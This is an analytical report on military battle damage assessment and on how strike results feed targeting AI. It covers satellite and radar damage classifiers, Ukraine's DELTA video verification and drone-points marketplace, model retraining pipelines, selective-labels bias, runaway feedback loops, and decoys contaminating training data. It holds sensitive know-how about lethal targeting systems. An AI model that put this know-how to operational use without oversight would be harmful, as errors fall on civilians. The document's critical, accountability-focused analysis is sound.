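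At the end of the Kosovo war in June 1999, General Henry Shelton, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, put Serb losses at about 120 tanks. NATO's review reduced this to 93 in September, and Newsweek reported in May 2000 that investigators on the ground had found 14 destroyed tanks. The 14 is a minimum, since Serb forces could have towed wrecks away before the investigators came. The true number is probably between 14 and 93.

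Assessors can also underestimate damage. Franzen writes that the Pentagon significantly raised its damage estimates for the December 1998 strikes on Iraq once it had reviewed all the evidence. In some cases, planners had waited several days to learn whether they needed to strike again.

### Comparing images from before and after

Automated assessment usually starts with two satellite images of the same place. Software lines them up, takes the outline of each building from the earlier image, and passes both images to a neural network. The network estimates the probability of each damage class, often pixel by pixel. The software then averages these probabilities over the building's outline and picks the most likely class. An alignment error of five metres moves the outline by ten pixels in an image with half-metre pixels, enough to put part of it over the street.

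Most of these networks learn from images of natural disasters. In 2019 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit ran a competition for damage classifiers and created the xBD dataset for it. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that xBD now covers about 850,000 buildings in 19 disasters and remains the reference benchmark. The dataset's four classes are no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed. Researchers in this field also use the abbreviation BDA, but to mean "building damage assessment", so a high score does not show whether a military target still works.

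Even the damage classes don't transfer neatly to war. In xBD, a house surrounded by floodwater can count as having major damage even if its walls are sound. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) notes that other datasets use different classes, including "possibly damaged", which records the annotator's doubt rather than the building's state. The paper also finds that models still have difficulty with regions and events they weren't trained on.

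Guo and colleagues found that all nine models they tested on xBD missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones. Disasters tend to damage whole neighbourhoods, so a model can score well by classifying the street instead of the individual building. This weakness matters especially for precision strikes, because a single missile leaves one damaged building among intact ones.

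To test whether the surroundings were responsible, the researchers moved images of intact buildings into damaged neighbourhoods without changing the buildings' pixels. In scenes other than floods, the models then classified 73% to 87% of these intact buildings as damaged. In a heavily bombed district, such a model could classify an undamaged command post as destroyed.

The problem is hard to see in the xBD benchmark because isolated damage is rare there. Only 10% of the damaged buildings in its non-flood events have mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes. The researchers built an add-on that assesses each building separately, which reduced errors caused by damaged surroundings by 40–69%. On a separate test with artificially isolated damage, it raised the detection rate from 1–6% to 13–39%, so the models still missed most of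 those buildings.

Researchers have also trained a classifier directly on war damage. *Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* (Knight, 2022), a review for the Pentagon, describes one for six Syrian cities that used repeated images to filter out errors. The classifier's AUC was above 0.9, meaning it would score a randomly chosen destroyed building higher than a randomly chosen intact one more than 90% of the time. But its average precision, a summary of precision across all thresholds, was only a little over 0.42. The two figures are compatible because destroyed buildings were rare in the sample.

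There is little public evidence of operational use. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) counts two formally documented deployments of satellite damage models, after a tornado in Mississippi and an earthquake in Turkey, both in 2023. Knight says that leading entries from the 2019 competition also assisted during the 2020 California wildfires, and lists the geospatial agency NGA among the users. None of these cases involved checking a military strike.

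### Radar, and what no overhead image shows

*An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine* (Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, 2024) uses free radar images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites to map damage across all of Ukraine. Its model compares the strength of radar echoes over three months with echoes from the same spot in 2020, before the full-scale invasion. The model was trained on damage that United Nations analysts had marked on sharper images.

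The researchers tested the model at places outside the training data:

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Undamaged examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 85% | 22% |
| 0.655 | 90% | 47% | 2.7% |

At the lower threshold, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 74.9%. The researchers chose the higher threshold for their maps to limit false alarms, although this meant missing more than half of the damage.

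The 90% precision depends on the share of damaged examples in the test set, which was roughly a third. In a district of 1,000 buildings with 30 damaged, the same error rates would produce about 14 correct alerts and 26 false ones, a precision of 35%. The study estimates that the first two years of war damaged more than 400,000 buildings nationwide, or 2.7% of the total. That share equals the false-positive rate in the test, so false alarms could make up much of the estimate. However, the national map scores whole buildings rather than test points, and its error rate may be lower.

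Radar can also compare the phase of the returning waves, which is each wave's position in its cycle. This reveals shifts much smaller than a pixel, but the processing is complex, and the cloud platform Dietrich and colleagues used didn't support it. Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek used phase to track damage in Gaza week by week. In 2025 they reported detecting 92.5% of the damage in United Nations reference data, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. Both rates are much better than in the Ukrainian study, and the extent of the damage in Gaza also helps. A method with these rates has a precision of about 99% where 60% of buildings are damaged, but about 70% where only 3% are.

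The Sentinel-1 pixels in the Ukrainian study are 10 metres wide, so the model missed some small buildings. It also marked farmland as damaged because ploughing and harvests change the radar echoes, so the researchers counted only pixels that fall on buildings. They recommend the tool for screening large areas before people look more closely.

Sharper images would still leave gaps. A bomb can wreck the machines inside a building while leaving only a metre-wide hole in the roof, or it can flatten a hangar that the enemy emptied the day before. From above, analysts can't see a basement, most of a side wall, or whether a repaired power line is live, and they usually can't see who was inside. To judge whether a site still works, they need intercepted signals, reports from people on the ground, or repeated observation to see whether lorries still come and go.

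### Ukraine's video record

Ukrainian units upload video of their strikes to DELTA, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology program, verify the results. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) cites Ministry of Defence figures of about 105,800 drone hits in January and 257,264 in October. In November the ministry put the year's total at more than two million.

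This is a much fuller record than armed forces had in earlier wars, and a second person checks it. The verifier can reject a clip that shows a miss, a decoy or a strike somebody has already reported. The volume limits how closely anyone can look. October's total averages about 8,300 hits a day, and checking each for two minutes would take 35 people working eight-hour shifts. Averre does not say how many clips the specialists reject or how often two of them disagree.

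A hit means the drone struck its intended target, whether or not it destroyed it. An exploding drone stops filming on impact, so its video can show where it struck but not what happened next. Another drone has to stay and film the result. Even then, it can be hard to tell whether a tank that isn't burning has a dead engine or could still drive away after dark.

Hits and losses measure different things. Suppose a unit records ten hits on six vehicles. One tank takes five drone hits before it burns, and the other five vehicles take one each. Two of those five are disabled and three drive off. The unit has ten genuine hits but only three disabled vehicles.

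The rise since January could reflect more drones, better aim, more complete reporting or a wider range of targets. The ministry's list includes motorcycles and enemy drones as well as tanks and oil refineries, so more hits in a month may not mean heavier Russian losses. Units also earn points for verified hits, which gives them a reason to upload every success. To calculate how often drones succeed, the ministry would need an equally complete record of failed flights. Developers who use DELTA's footage to train models also can't tell from a "hit" label whether the target survived.

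### Civilian harm as a missing field

BDA measures what happened to the target, and its standard categories don't cover the people nearby. Sgro lists collateral damage assessment as a separate product. That assessment can include the collapse of a neighbouring house seen in imagery, but finding out who died there requires witnesses, hospital records and names, and may take months.

In the US military, an inquiry into civilian deaths usually begins with a report from someone such as a pilot, a journalist, a relative or a monitoring group like Airwars. There are good reasons to keep the inquiry separate from the staff who planned the strike, because they have an interest in the outcome and the findings may lead to compensation or prosecution. But separate investigators can still use the same identification number for the strike as the planners.

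Without a shared number, investigators have to match records by time and place. Suppose a relative reports that a bomb killed a family near a market on the evening of 3 May. The strike log contains three strikes within 500 metres, but it uses Greenwich time, so a strike after midnight local time is listed under 3 May, and another may be listed under a different date. The investigators could pick the wrong strike, or conclude that the force carried out no strikes there.

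A correct match is of little use if it stays in the investigators' files. If planners expected two deaths in each of 50 warehouse strikes and investigators found 150 in total, the estimates missed a third of the deaths. Only someone who can see both sets of records will discover this error. Unless someone does, the next estimate will use the same assumptions about how many people are in a warehouse.

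A usable strike record also needs separate values for "harm found", "none found after an inquiry" and "not checked". Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes, investigates 40 and finds civilian deaths in 25. If the database leaves the field blank for the other 975, they all appear to have harmed nobody, even though investigators found no deaths in 15 and nobody checked the remaining 960.

The strike on the school in Minab would probably look like a success on the physical scale. A functional assessment based on the outdated target record could show that the naval base had lost a building. To record the error, the database needs to link the strike to evidence of who was in the building and how they used it.

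## Retraining models on battlefield results

Developers can learn from a strike record only if they work out which part of the system the result concerns. If a missile hits a radar but the radar keeps transmitting, they have reason to lower their estimate of how well that missile disables radars. The model that found the radar was right, so this result is no reason to retrain it.

### What the results can update

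Developers or planners could update four parts of the system after a strike, and each needs different evidence.

| Part | What changes | Evidence needed | What a damage assessment supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | The model's parameters, also called weights | Images from before the strike, with proof of what the object was | Often nothing, since damage does not show identity |
| Fusion settings | Assumed sensor errors and gates | The object's true position, compared with each sensor's report | An impact point, which includes the weapon's own error |
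| Weapon estimates | The chance that a weapon disables a type of target | Counts of successes and failures | The outcome itself |
| Ranking of proposals | How much speed, cost and civilian harm count | Results of different options in similar cases, and the commander's priorities | The result of the chosen option only |

Weapon estimates are the easiest to update because the update takes only simple arithmetic and doesn't change any neural network. Suppose planners estimate that weapon B disables a certain type of target 70% of the time, and they give this estimate the same weight as seven successes in ten earlier strikes. If B then succeeds once in ten new strikes, the total is eight successes in 20, so the new estimate is 40%. In the earlier assignment example, the same drop changed which plan was best.

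Fusion settings are harder to tune from battlefield results, because a crater 20 metres from a launcher could mean that the tracker misplaced the launcher, that the weapon missed its aim point, or both. The ranking is harder still, because if a large bomb damages a neighbouring house, nobody can observe whether a smaller one would have disabled the target and spared the house.

### The evidence for "self-learning"

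The claim that the system learns from damage assessments rests mainly on the TIME essay and David Ignatius's Washington Post column *How the algorithm tipped the balance in Ukraine*. Ignatius wrote the column after Palantir staff, with their chief executive's approval, showed him the software in Kyiv. He writes that assessments go back into the network after each strike "to strengthen the predictive models", but he does not identify the models or explain how they change. He also writes that users can check afterwards whether their intelligence was accurate and update the system, which could simply mean correcting a database entry.

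Probasco describes a more modest arrangement, in which MSS can store damage assessments, but the improvements come from the 90-day development cycles. Contractors' engineers worked beside soldiers during exercises and noted which features frustrated them. The program sometimes gave several computer-vision vendors the same task to test different approaches. ECS Federal, the contractor that integrated the software, brought in new companies and dropped others.

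None of this involves retraining a model on damage assessments. Neither Probasco's study nor the two press accounts document such retraining, and no other public source appears to. Her study can't rule it out, because she deliberately left out operational details of MSS, and developers may have added it since.

Two documented practices come close to retraining models on strike results. The US Navy has retrained models on sensor data from an exercise that involved no strikes. Ukraine trains models on combat footage, much of it from DELTA, the system that also stores strike videos. The footage supplies the images, but annotators still have to label the objects in them, which differs from using the verdict "destroyed" as the training label.

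### A retraining cycle

A hypothetical model finds 80% of trucks in summer but only 30% in snow, so its developers start by collecting winter footage. If they keep only frames in which the model raised an alert, they will have few examples of the trucks it missed, so they also need frames chosen at random. *Project Linchpin aims to set Army on sustainable path toward integrating AI* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that training may need only a small fraction of many hours of video, and that extracting the useful footage is largely manual work.

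Next, people annotate the frames by drawing a box around every truck. At a minute each, 20,000 frames take 333 hours. If two people annotate each frame separately, the work takes twice as many hours, but their disagreements show which cases are unclear.

Using analysts' clicks as labels would take less work but be much riskier. In the earlier base-rate example, the model raised 288 alerts, of which 198 were false. If hurried analysts accepted all the correct alerts and half of the false ones, 99 of the 189 accepted labels, or 52%, would be wrong. The ten vehicles that the model missed would be labeled as background, so the new model would be trained to repeat both kinds of error.

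The developers split the footage into a training set, a smaller set for adjusting settings, and a test set. They should keep all the footage from a given flight in the same set. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so if the developers train on one and test on the other, the model can score well by memorizing a particular truck. Reserving the latest flights for the test also helps, because the model will have to work on footage recorded after its training data.

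Training usually starts from the old parameters and continues on a mixture of old and new images. If the developers used only snow, the model could lose some of its ability to find trucks in summer. They then compare the two versions, with thresholds set to give the same number of false alerts per hour:

| Test footage | Recall of old model | Recall of new model |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 30% | 70% |
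| Summer fields | 80% | 78% |
| Desert | 82% | 60% |
| Average | 64% | 69% |

The average has improved, but a unit in the desert would be worse off. The developers could release the new version only to units in snow, or add desert images and train again. The size of the test also matters, because with 100 trucks in the snow footage, sampling error alone is about nine percentage points either way.

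Before full deployment, the new model can run in the background for a week while operators still see the old model's alerts. Developers can then examine cases where the two models disagree. Every detection should include the version number of the model that produced it.

Once the model is in use, somebody has to monitor it. If analysts check alerts carefully, the share they reject gives a rough idea of precision. Estimating recall still means searching a random sample of frames without alerts for targets the model missed. A change in the average confidence score or image brightness can give an early warning, but it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

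If the new model does badly, the developers roll back to the previous version. Restoring the old model won't remove the faulty version's false detections, which may already have become tracks or entries on a target list. If each record includes the version number of the model that produced it, staff can find the affected records and recheck them.

Maven had several of these steps. According to Probasco, the MORSE Corporation ran continuous testing and evaluation alongside the 90-day cycle, but she gives no test scores. The operators who switched off algorithms with declining accuracy were doing a manual form of rollback. This works for errors operators can see, such as boxes around rocks, but they are less likely to notice when a model misses more trucks, so they have less reason to turn it off.

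Probasco also writes that General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the 18th Airborne Corps, judged the team by targeting efficiency instead of software milestones. This let the developers change direction quickly. But targeting can become more efficient without the detector becoming more accurate, so the program also needed MORSE's tests.

### Drift at sea and Project AMMO

Drift can come from a change in the images or in the correct label. Snow changes how a truck looks, so developers can add pictures of trucks in snow. If an army starts using a type of van that only civilians used before, the van looks the same but the old label is no longer reliable. Adding new pictures isn't enough, because the model would still learn from the old ones that every such van is civilian. If both soldiers and civilians now use the van, no label based on appearance alone will be right every time.

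The images that underwater drones collect when searching for mines vary greatly. The U.S. Navy's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* states that developers built existing recognition software for uniform seabeds with little marine life. In coastal waters, the software has trouble telling targets from the clutter that marine life creates. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, said that the bottom of the Red Sea "looks different from the bottom of the ocean off Hawaii", according to a page by the vendor Latent AI.

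Operators of the Lionfish underwater drone used to update its software by pulling it out and mailing it to engineers, who returned it six months later, according to Doug Beck, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) (Taylor (2024), in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*). The Navy and DIU set up Project AMMO to shorten this cycle. DIU's *Arize Ai — AMMO* lists what such a pipeline needs: monitoring after deployment, getting data out of the vehicle, retraining, compiling the model for the vehicle's hardware, and validation before redeployment. Compiling can involve rounding the model's numbers so that it fits on a small chip, which may change its scores, so developers have to test the compiled version as well as the original.

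The Navy tried the pipeline in an exercise in autumn 2023. An official quoted by Domino, one of the vendors, said that the team collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent the updated models back out. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that update time fell 97%, from six months to a few days. Latent AI says the old process took "up to six months", so the comparison may use its slowest case. Verdict traces the figure to a DIU blog post, so it comes from an official demonstration and is not only a sales claim. The figure measures speed, and none of these accounts gives recall or false alarms before and after the update.

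Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that the project was expanding beyond mines. Spending has also grown. In April 2026, during the effort to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (Stone, 2026) reports that the software combines sonar and camera data and lets the Navy monitor models in the field, identify failures and send out corrections.

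Domino's chief operating officer told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". This was a vendor's hypothetical example, and the old process is usually said to take six months. The one-week estimate also depends on the Navy having suitable recordings of Iranian mines. Faster software shortens the time between getting the data and using it, but not the time it takes to find or simulate the mines.

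Mine-hunting is well suited to retraining. After sonar detects a suspicious object, the crew can often inspect it with a camera before anyone destroys it. They can then label the object from the camera images, independently of the sonar model. Forces that strike a distant building rarely get such a label.

### The Army's Project Linchpin

The Army's version, Project Linchpin, began as a central pipeline for many programs. Bharat Patel, its product lead, told DefenseScoop in 2023 that having every sensor program build its own pipeline would be unaffordable. At first, data collection teams would gather examples from each program.

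European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (2025) describes a cycle in which staff validate data, train and deploy models, monitor their performance and refine them using feedback from users. In a briefing, the U.S. Army (2024) added that the program would continuously assess competing companies' products. User feedback helps find problems, but users mostly report errors they notice, so the assessments also need test data chosen independently of user complaints.

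Patel planned to have developers build a model for radar images in TITAN, the Army's ground station for sensor data, and then adapt it for aircraft. Reusing models avoids duplicate work, but a labelling error in the shared training data could affect both systems.

In October 2025, the Army said it would rename Linchpin and bring it under its new command network (Minadeo, 2025, *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances*). Two months later, an Army official said he wanted developers and soldiers to be able to fine-tune models at the edge, on equipment close to the fighting. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, also reports that data and computing power are much scarcer there.

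Local fine-tuning could correct drift within days, since the unit already has pictures of its own surroundings. But a small unit may have only a few dozen confirmed examples, too few to test the result well. Testers could also be overloaded, because if 20 units each updated a model once a week, there would be more than 1,000 versions to check in a year. A central team could set limits, for instance by letting units adjust thresholds but requiring a full test before anyone changes the weights.

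### Ukraine's supply of training data

Ukraine has much more combat footage than most armed forces, and it now lets outside developers train models on that footage. Its largest known collection is on Avengers Labs, a platform built by the team behind DELTA. The collection has about five million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says new ones are added continually. The frames show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and aircraft, including Shahed attack drones.

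The number of frames overstates the dataset's variety, so the number of drone flights is a better guide. At 30 frames a second, five million frames would be only 46 hours of continuous video. Annotators probably choose frames further apart, and UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's exclusive war data trains AI* reports that the footage comes from "tens of thousands" of combat drone flights. If there were 50,000 flights, each would supply 100 frames on average. Many of those would show the same vehicle, but the dataset is still unusually varied.

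The ministry names two common uses for models trained on this data. In one, an operator selects a target and the drone steers itself for the last part of its flight. In the other, a drone enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts according to its mission settings. A wrong label in the training data is more dangerous in the second case, because there may be no operator to notice that the drone has mistaken a tractor for a tank.

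A separate platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, opened in January 2026 and uses Palantir's software. It focuses on aerial targets, especially Shahed drones, and at first only Ukrainian companies could use it because the data was sensitive (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). Companies must pass a security check before training and testing models there (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*).

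By June, more than 100 companies had access to Brave1 Dataroom. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes ordinary and thermal images from different sensors, times of day and types of weather, and this variety helps against drift. The ministry says the data significantly improves accuracy but publishes no before-and-after scores.

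Foreign governments have joined as well. In April, Ukraine announced that German partners would get battlefield data from DELTA and other systems, Antoniuk reports. Britain became the first foreign partner of Avengers Labs under an agreement signed on 24 August. Ninety-two British companies applied and 12 were accepted, according to Averre. Denmark followed on 18 November, when its Defence AI Centre received permission to train its own models on the platform (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI*, 2026).

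Partners can't download the dataset. They work inside a secure environment, and Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay to protect troops who are still fighting (Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). These precautions are sensible, but a partner without direct access can't freely search for wrong labels or check that frames from one flight haven't ended up in both the training and the test data. Because of the delay, a partner's model may also not be trained on a new type of camouflage until some time after it appears.

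A model trained in Ukraine may not work elsewhere. One of the first British projects uses Ukrainian data and buried fibre-optic cables to detect intruders at a defence site in Britain. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* lists protesters among the people the system should detect. People walking near a British base differ from soldiers at the front, and nearly all are harmless, so the developers will need local test data.

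Private companies also sell such data. The American firm Enabled Intelligence offers more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war, according to *Half a Million Hours of Ukraine Drone Footage Added to AI Dataset* (Zavadska, 2026). Hours of footage can't be compared with numbers of annotated frames, because a detector can learn to name objects only from labelled footage.

### Destroyed does not mean correctly identified

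Suppose a force strikes 100 buildings that are listed in its records as command posts. Only 60 are command posts, and the weapons destroy 90% of those 60 and 90% of the other 40. To get more training examples, a developer then labels every destroyed building "command post" and every surviving one "not a command post".

| | Really a command post | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 54 | 36 |
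| Still standing | 6 | 4 |

Of the 90 new examples labelled "command post", 36 (40%) are wrong. Of the ten labelled "not a command post", six are wrong. The damage label measures how well the weapon worked, and in this example it has no connection with what the building was.

Using the strike on the school at Minab as training data would produce this error. A model trained on the strike's result and the outdated record would learn to associate features of a school, such as painted walls and a play area, with a military site. The same problem applies to people, since a man's death in a strike does not show that he was a fighter.

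A useful label requires evidence of what the object was. Secondary explosions may point to stored ammunition, although a fuel depot can also explode. Captured documents, a visit to the site or several weeks of earlier observation are usually better evidence. If none of these exist, the label should be "identity unknown", and developers should leave the example out of the training data.

### Outcomes only for approved strikes

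Even a perfect investigation of every strike would leave a gap, because investigations cover only the proposals that somebody approved. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named and analysed it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail decisions. A court can find out whether a defendant commits a crime while awaiting trial only if a judge releases them.

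For strikes, let A = 1 if reviewers approve a proposal and A = 0 if they reject it. Let Y = 1 if the object really was a valid target and Y = 0 if it wasn't. Investigations after strikes reveal Y only for cases with A = 1. From these, the force can calculate the precision of its approvals, P(Y = 1 | A = 1), which is the share of approved targets that were valid. The recall of its approvals is the share of valid targets that reviewers approved:

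P(A = 1 | Y = 1) = P(Y = 1, A = 1) / [P(Y = 1, A = 1) + P(Y = 1, A = 0)]

The last term is the share of all proposals that were valid but rejected, and strike results contain no information about it.

Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 proposals and approve 600, and investigators later find that 540 of these were valid. The precision is 90%. The recall depends on the 400 rejected proposals:

| Valid targets among the 400 rejected | Recall of the approvals |
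|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 40 | 93% |
| 200 | 73% |
| 400 | 57% |

All four rows are consistent with the same strike results. The table also leaves out targets that the software never proposed, so the recall of the whole chain is lower still.

Training on approved cases also leaves out the proposals that reviewers rejected. If reviewers reject nearly every proposal to strike a truck beside a farmhouse, because they know that most of these trucks belong to farmers, few such trucks will appear among the strike results. The model then gets almost no correctly labeled examples of farm trucks, so it can't learn what the reviewers knew. It may keep proposing them, and if commanders later assign fewer reviewers because the approved strikes look accurate, more of those proposals will get through.

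The bail study used differences between judges to estimate some of the missing outcomes. If strict and lenient judges receive similar cases, the lenient judges' extra releases show what happens to some defendants whom the strict judges would have detained. A force could compare strict and lenient reviewers in a similar way, but nobody can justify approving doubtful strikes to obtain data. It could more safely keep watching a sample of the rejected sites, since a week of observation may show whether a suspected depot receives ammunition or civilian goods.

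UNITED24 Media describes training footage of attacks on soldiers and vehicles, in which drivers swerve and soldiers jump to escape. These videos show targets that a crew had already found and decided to attack. They are good examples of visible targets, but they contain few vehicles that crews overlooked and few civilian vehicles that crews chose to leave alone. To include those, Avengers would also need footage from ordinary surveillance flights. The ministry doesn't publish how much of its dataset comes from such flights.

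### How a small lead becomes a large one

Selection can also distort where a force looks for targets. Suppose two areas have equal enemy activity, but the records show 12 past finds in the north and 10 in the south. Every day, the software sends all the sensors to the area with more finds, where they find five targets. After ten days, the records show 62 finds in the north and still 10 in the south.

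The north's share of the finds has risen from 55% to 86%, although the two areas are equally active. After 100 days the record would contain 512 finds in the north and 10 in the south. The distortion comes from the rule for choosing where to look. Each new find is real, so neither a perfect detector nor perfect damage assessment would prevent it.

If every enemy unit moved south on day 11, the sensors would find nothing more in the north. But the north's total would stay at 62 and the south's at 10, so the sensors would stay in the north indefinitely. Counting only the last week's finds would fix this part of the problem.

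In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues proved that a similar effect occurs when software sends police to a neighbourhood with a probability proportional to the number of crimes already recorded there. They modelled this as a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a coloured ball, returns it and adds another of the same colour. If two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, early luck can permanently affect each one's share of recorded crime. If one has a slightly higher rate, the model eventually sends nearly all the patrols there.

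The researchers also found that crimes reported by residents reduce the effect but don't remove it. The military equivalent would be reports from civilians, or from sensors that the software doesn't direct. The comparison is limited because enemy forces move to avoid surveillance and human staff override the software's suggestions. There is no public evidence that MSS or DELTA directs sensors by a rule this simple, so the example shows a risk that developers should test for.

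Retraining can strengthen the loop. Most new training images would come from the north, so the detector would become better at spotting targets against northern fields and buildings. It would then find more targets per hour in the north, which would look like further evidence of enemy activity there.

### Audits, reweighting and fixed tests

A random audit breaks the loop by reserving some sensor time for places the software did not choose. Suppose a coin toss decides which area the sensors watch on 10% of days, and the software sends them north on the rest. In 100 days, they would spend about 95 days in the north and five in the south. They would find about 475 targets in the north and 25 in the south, or about five per day in each area.

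Those raw totals are still misleading, but the force can now reweight them by dividing each total by the probability that the sensors watched that area on a given day. This gives 475/0.95 = 500 for the north and 25/0.05 = 500 for the south. Under the original rule, the probability for the south was zero, so no formula could recover the missing data. Ensign and colleagues propose a related correction, which gives a find less weight if the software was already likely to send a patrol to that area.

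The corrected estimate for the south depends on only about five days. If chance reduced them to three, the estimate would fall from 500 to 300. More audit time would make the estimate steadier but would take sensors away from places where staff expect to find something. A commander may refuse to do that during a battle, so the audit needs to be small enough that people will carry it out.

Audits of rejected proposals work the same way. If staff watch a random 50 of the 400 rejected sites and find that five were valid, the best estimate for all 400 is 40 valid sites. The recall of the approvals would then be about 93%. Both figures depend on the accuracy of the later observation, and a site's use may change while staff are watching it.

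Independent labels can correct errors that reweighting can't. If an old database wrongly labels a school as a barracks, changing the example's weight leaves the label wrong. Annotators should judge an image before they see the model's answer, and investigators should have sources that the original target record did not use. Checking labels this way is expensive, so a force may be able to afford it only for a random sample. With even 200 carefully checked examples, it can tell whether 2% or 20% of a million labels are wrong.

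A fixed test set lets developers compare model versions on the same images. Without one, a new model may seem better only because this month's footage was clearer. But a fixed set becomes outdated as the enemy adds nets or uses different vehicles. Developers can also accidentally fit their models to it if they check their scores after every small change. They usually keep the old set, limit how often they use it, and add a new random sample in each cycle. They can then check for lost abilities on the old set and measure performance in current conditions on the new sample.

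### Decoys and other contaminated data

An enemy can use decoys to corrupt training data without breaking into a computer. If a drone hits an inflatable launcher and the verifier takes it for a real one, the clip enters the database as a successful strike. Suppose 40 of the 100 "launchers" that a force hits in a month are decoys, and developers add pictures of all 100 to the training set, labeled as launchers. The retrained model will be more likely to mistake decoys for launchers. It will propose more decoys as targets, crews will hit more of them, and decoys may make up an even larger share of the next training set.

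Militaries have falsely reported targets as destroyed at scale without machine learning, as they did with Scud launchers in the Gulf War. Retraining a model on such reports could make the errors last longer, because a false report would affect the model's later detections as well as the count of enemy losses.

Contamination can endanger civilians too. If soldiers travel in ordinary vans and a force labels every van it strikes as a military vehicle, the new model may raise more alerts for vans of the same type. This error can occur even if every label is correct, because the training set has too few civilian vans for comparison.

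Developers can reduce the risk by holding back new labels until a second type of evidence, such as a heat signature or radio traffic, supports them. This slows the cycle that projects like AMMO are meant to shorten. A force could use a quick update to lower a threshold or warn operators, and wait for better evidence before changing a model's weights. Confirmed decoys are valuable training examples if they are labeled "decoy".

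When developers discover a contaminated batch after training, they have to return to a version of the model from before the batch or retrain without it, because deleting the images doesn't remove their effect on the model's weights. They therefore need a record of which images went into which model. In Ukraine, the Brave1 specialists who verify strike videos could be a safeguard, but neither Averre nor the ministry explains whether the people who annotate frames for Avengers find out when a verifier has identified a target as a decoy.

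## How results change tactics, weapons and incentives

A verified strike video can change how Ukraine fights without anyone retraining a model. Under the government's Army of Drones Bonus program, units earn points for confirmed results and spend them on equipment. Officials use the same records to compare weapons and units, and they change the point values to get units to go after different targets.

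### From a strike to a purchase

In April 2026 a drone from Ukraine's Spartan Brigade attacked a Russian soldier in a field. The drone's video ended as he tried to run, and a surveillance drone then filmed his body. The brigade submitted both videos to the program, which requires at least two for each claim, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). The newspaper could not verify the footage independently.

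If the verifiers at Brave1 accept a claim like this, the unit receives points. The current values are secret, but Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, wrote in 2025 that an infantryman was worth 12 points. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) reports that the National Guard has collected over 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million. At about $115 a point, 12 points would be worth almost $1,400. A Vampire, a large bomber drone, cost 43 points in April 2025, according to UNITED24 Media, so four 12-point strikes would earn enough to buy one.

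The unit then orders from Brave1 Market, an online catalogue. The Defence Procurement Agency handles the contract, and the maker delivers directly to the unit. The first buyer, the 3rd Assault Brigade, received its drones six days after ordering (Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* later put the average delivery time at about ten days.

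Averre, citing the defence ministry, reports that the marketplace had delivered more than 774,000 items by November 2026. An item can be anything from a component to a ground robot. h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026) reports a larger total, over 1.5 million drones and other items, for the agency's wider ordering system since July 2025. Orders from Brave1 Market also pass through that system, so adding the two totals would probably count many deliveries twice.

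### What makers and commanders learn

Drone makers used to contact units one by one to ask how their drones performed. Since January 2026 they have had a dashboard showing each product's hits, points, rank and share of purchases, according to ArmyInform's *Real-Time feedback* (2026). They can also see what types of target a product hit, how far from the front line, and which units use it, according to DSEI Gateway. A company whose drone rarely hits anything beyond a certain distance can ask the units using it why.

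Hit counts favour companies that sell many drones. In June, General Cherry ranked first among makers of FPV drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera, with more than 20,000 verified hits (Euromaidan Press). If one company's drones scored 2,000 hits in 10,000 launches and another's scored 400 in 1,000, the first company would rank higher even though its drones hit half as often. Neither description of the dashboard mentions failed flights.

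A count also doesn't show why a drone missed. UNITED24 Media reports that in October 2025 the procurement agency's system began letting soldiers rate drones from 1 to 5 and comment on build quality and resistance to interference. A comment that a drone lost its signal near a jammer is more useful to an engineer than a lower rank. At first only military users could see the ratings, but the agency planned to open them to makers.

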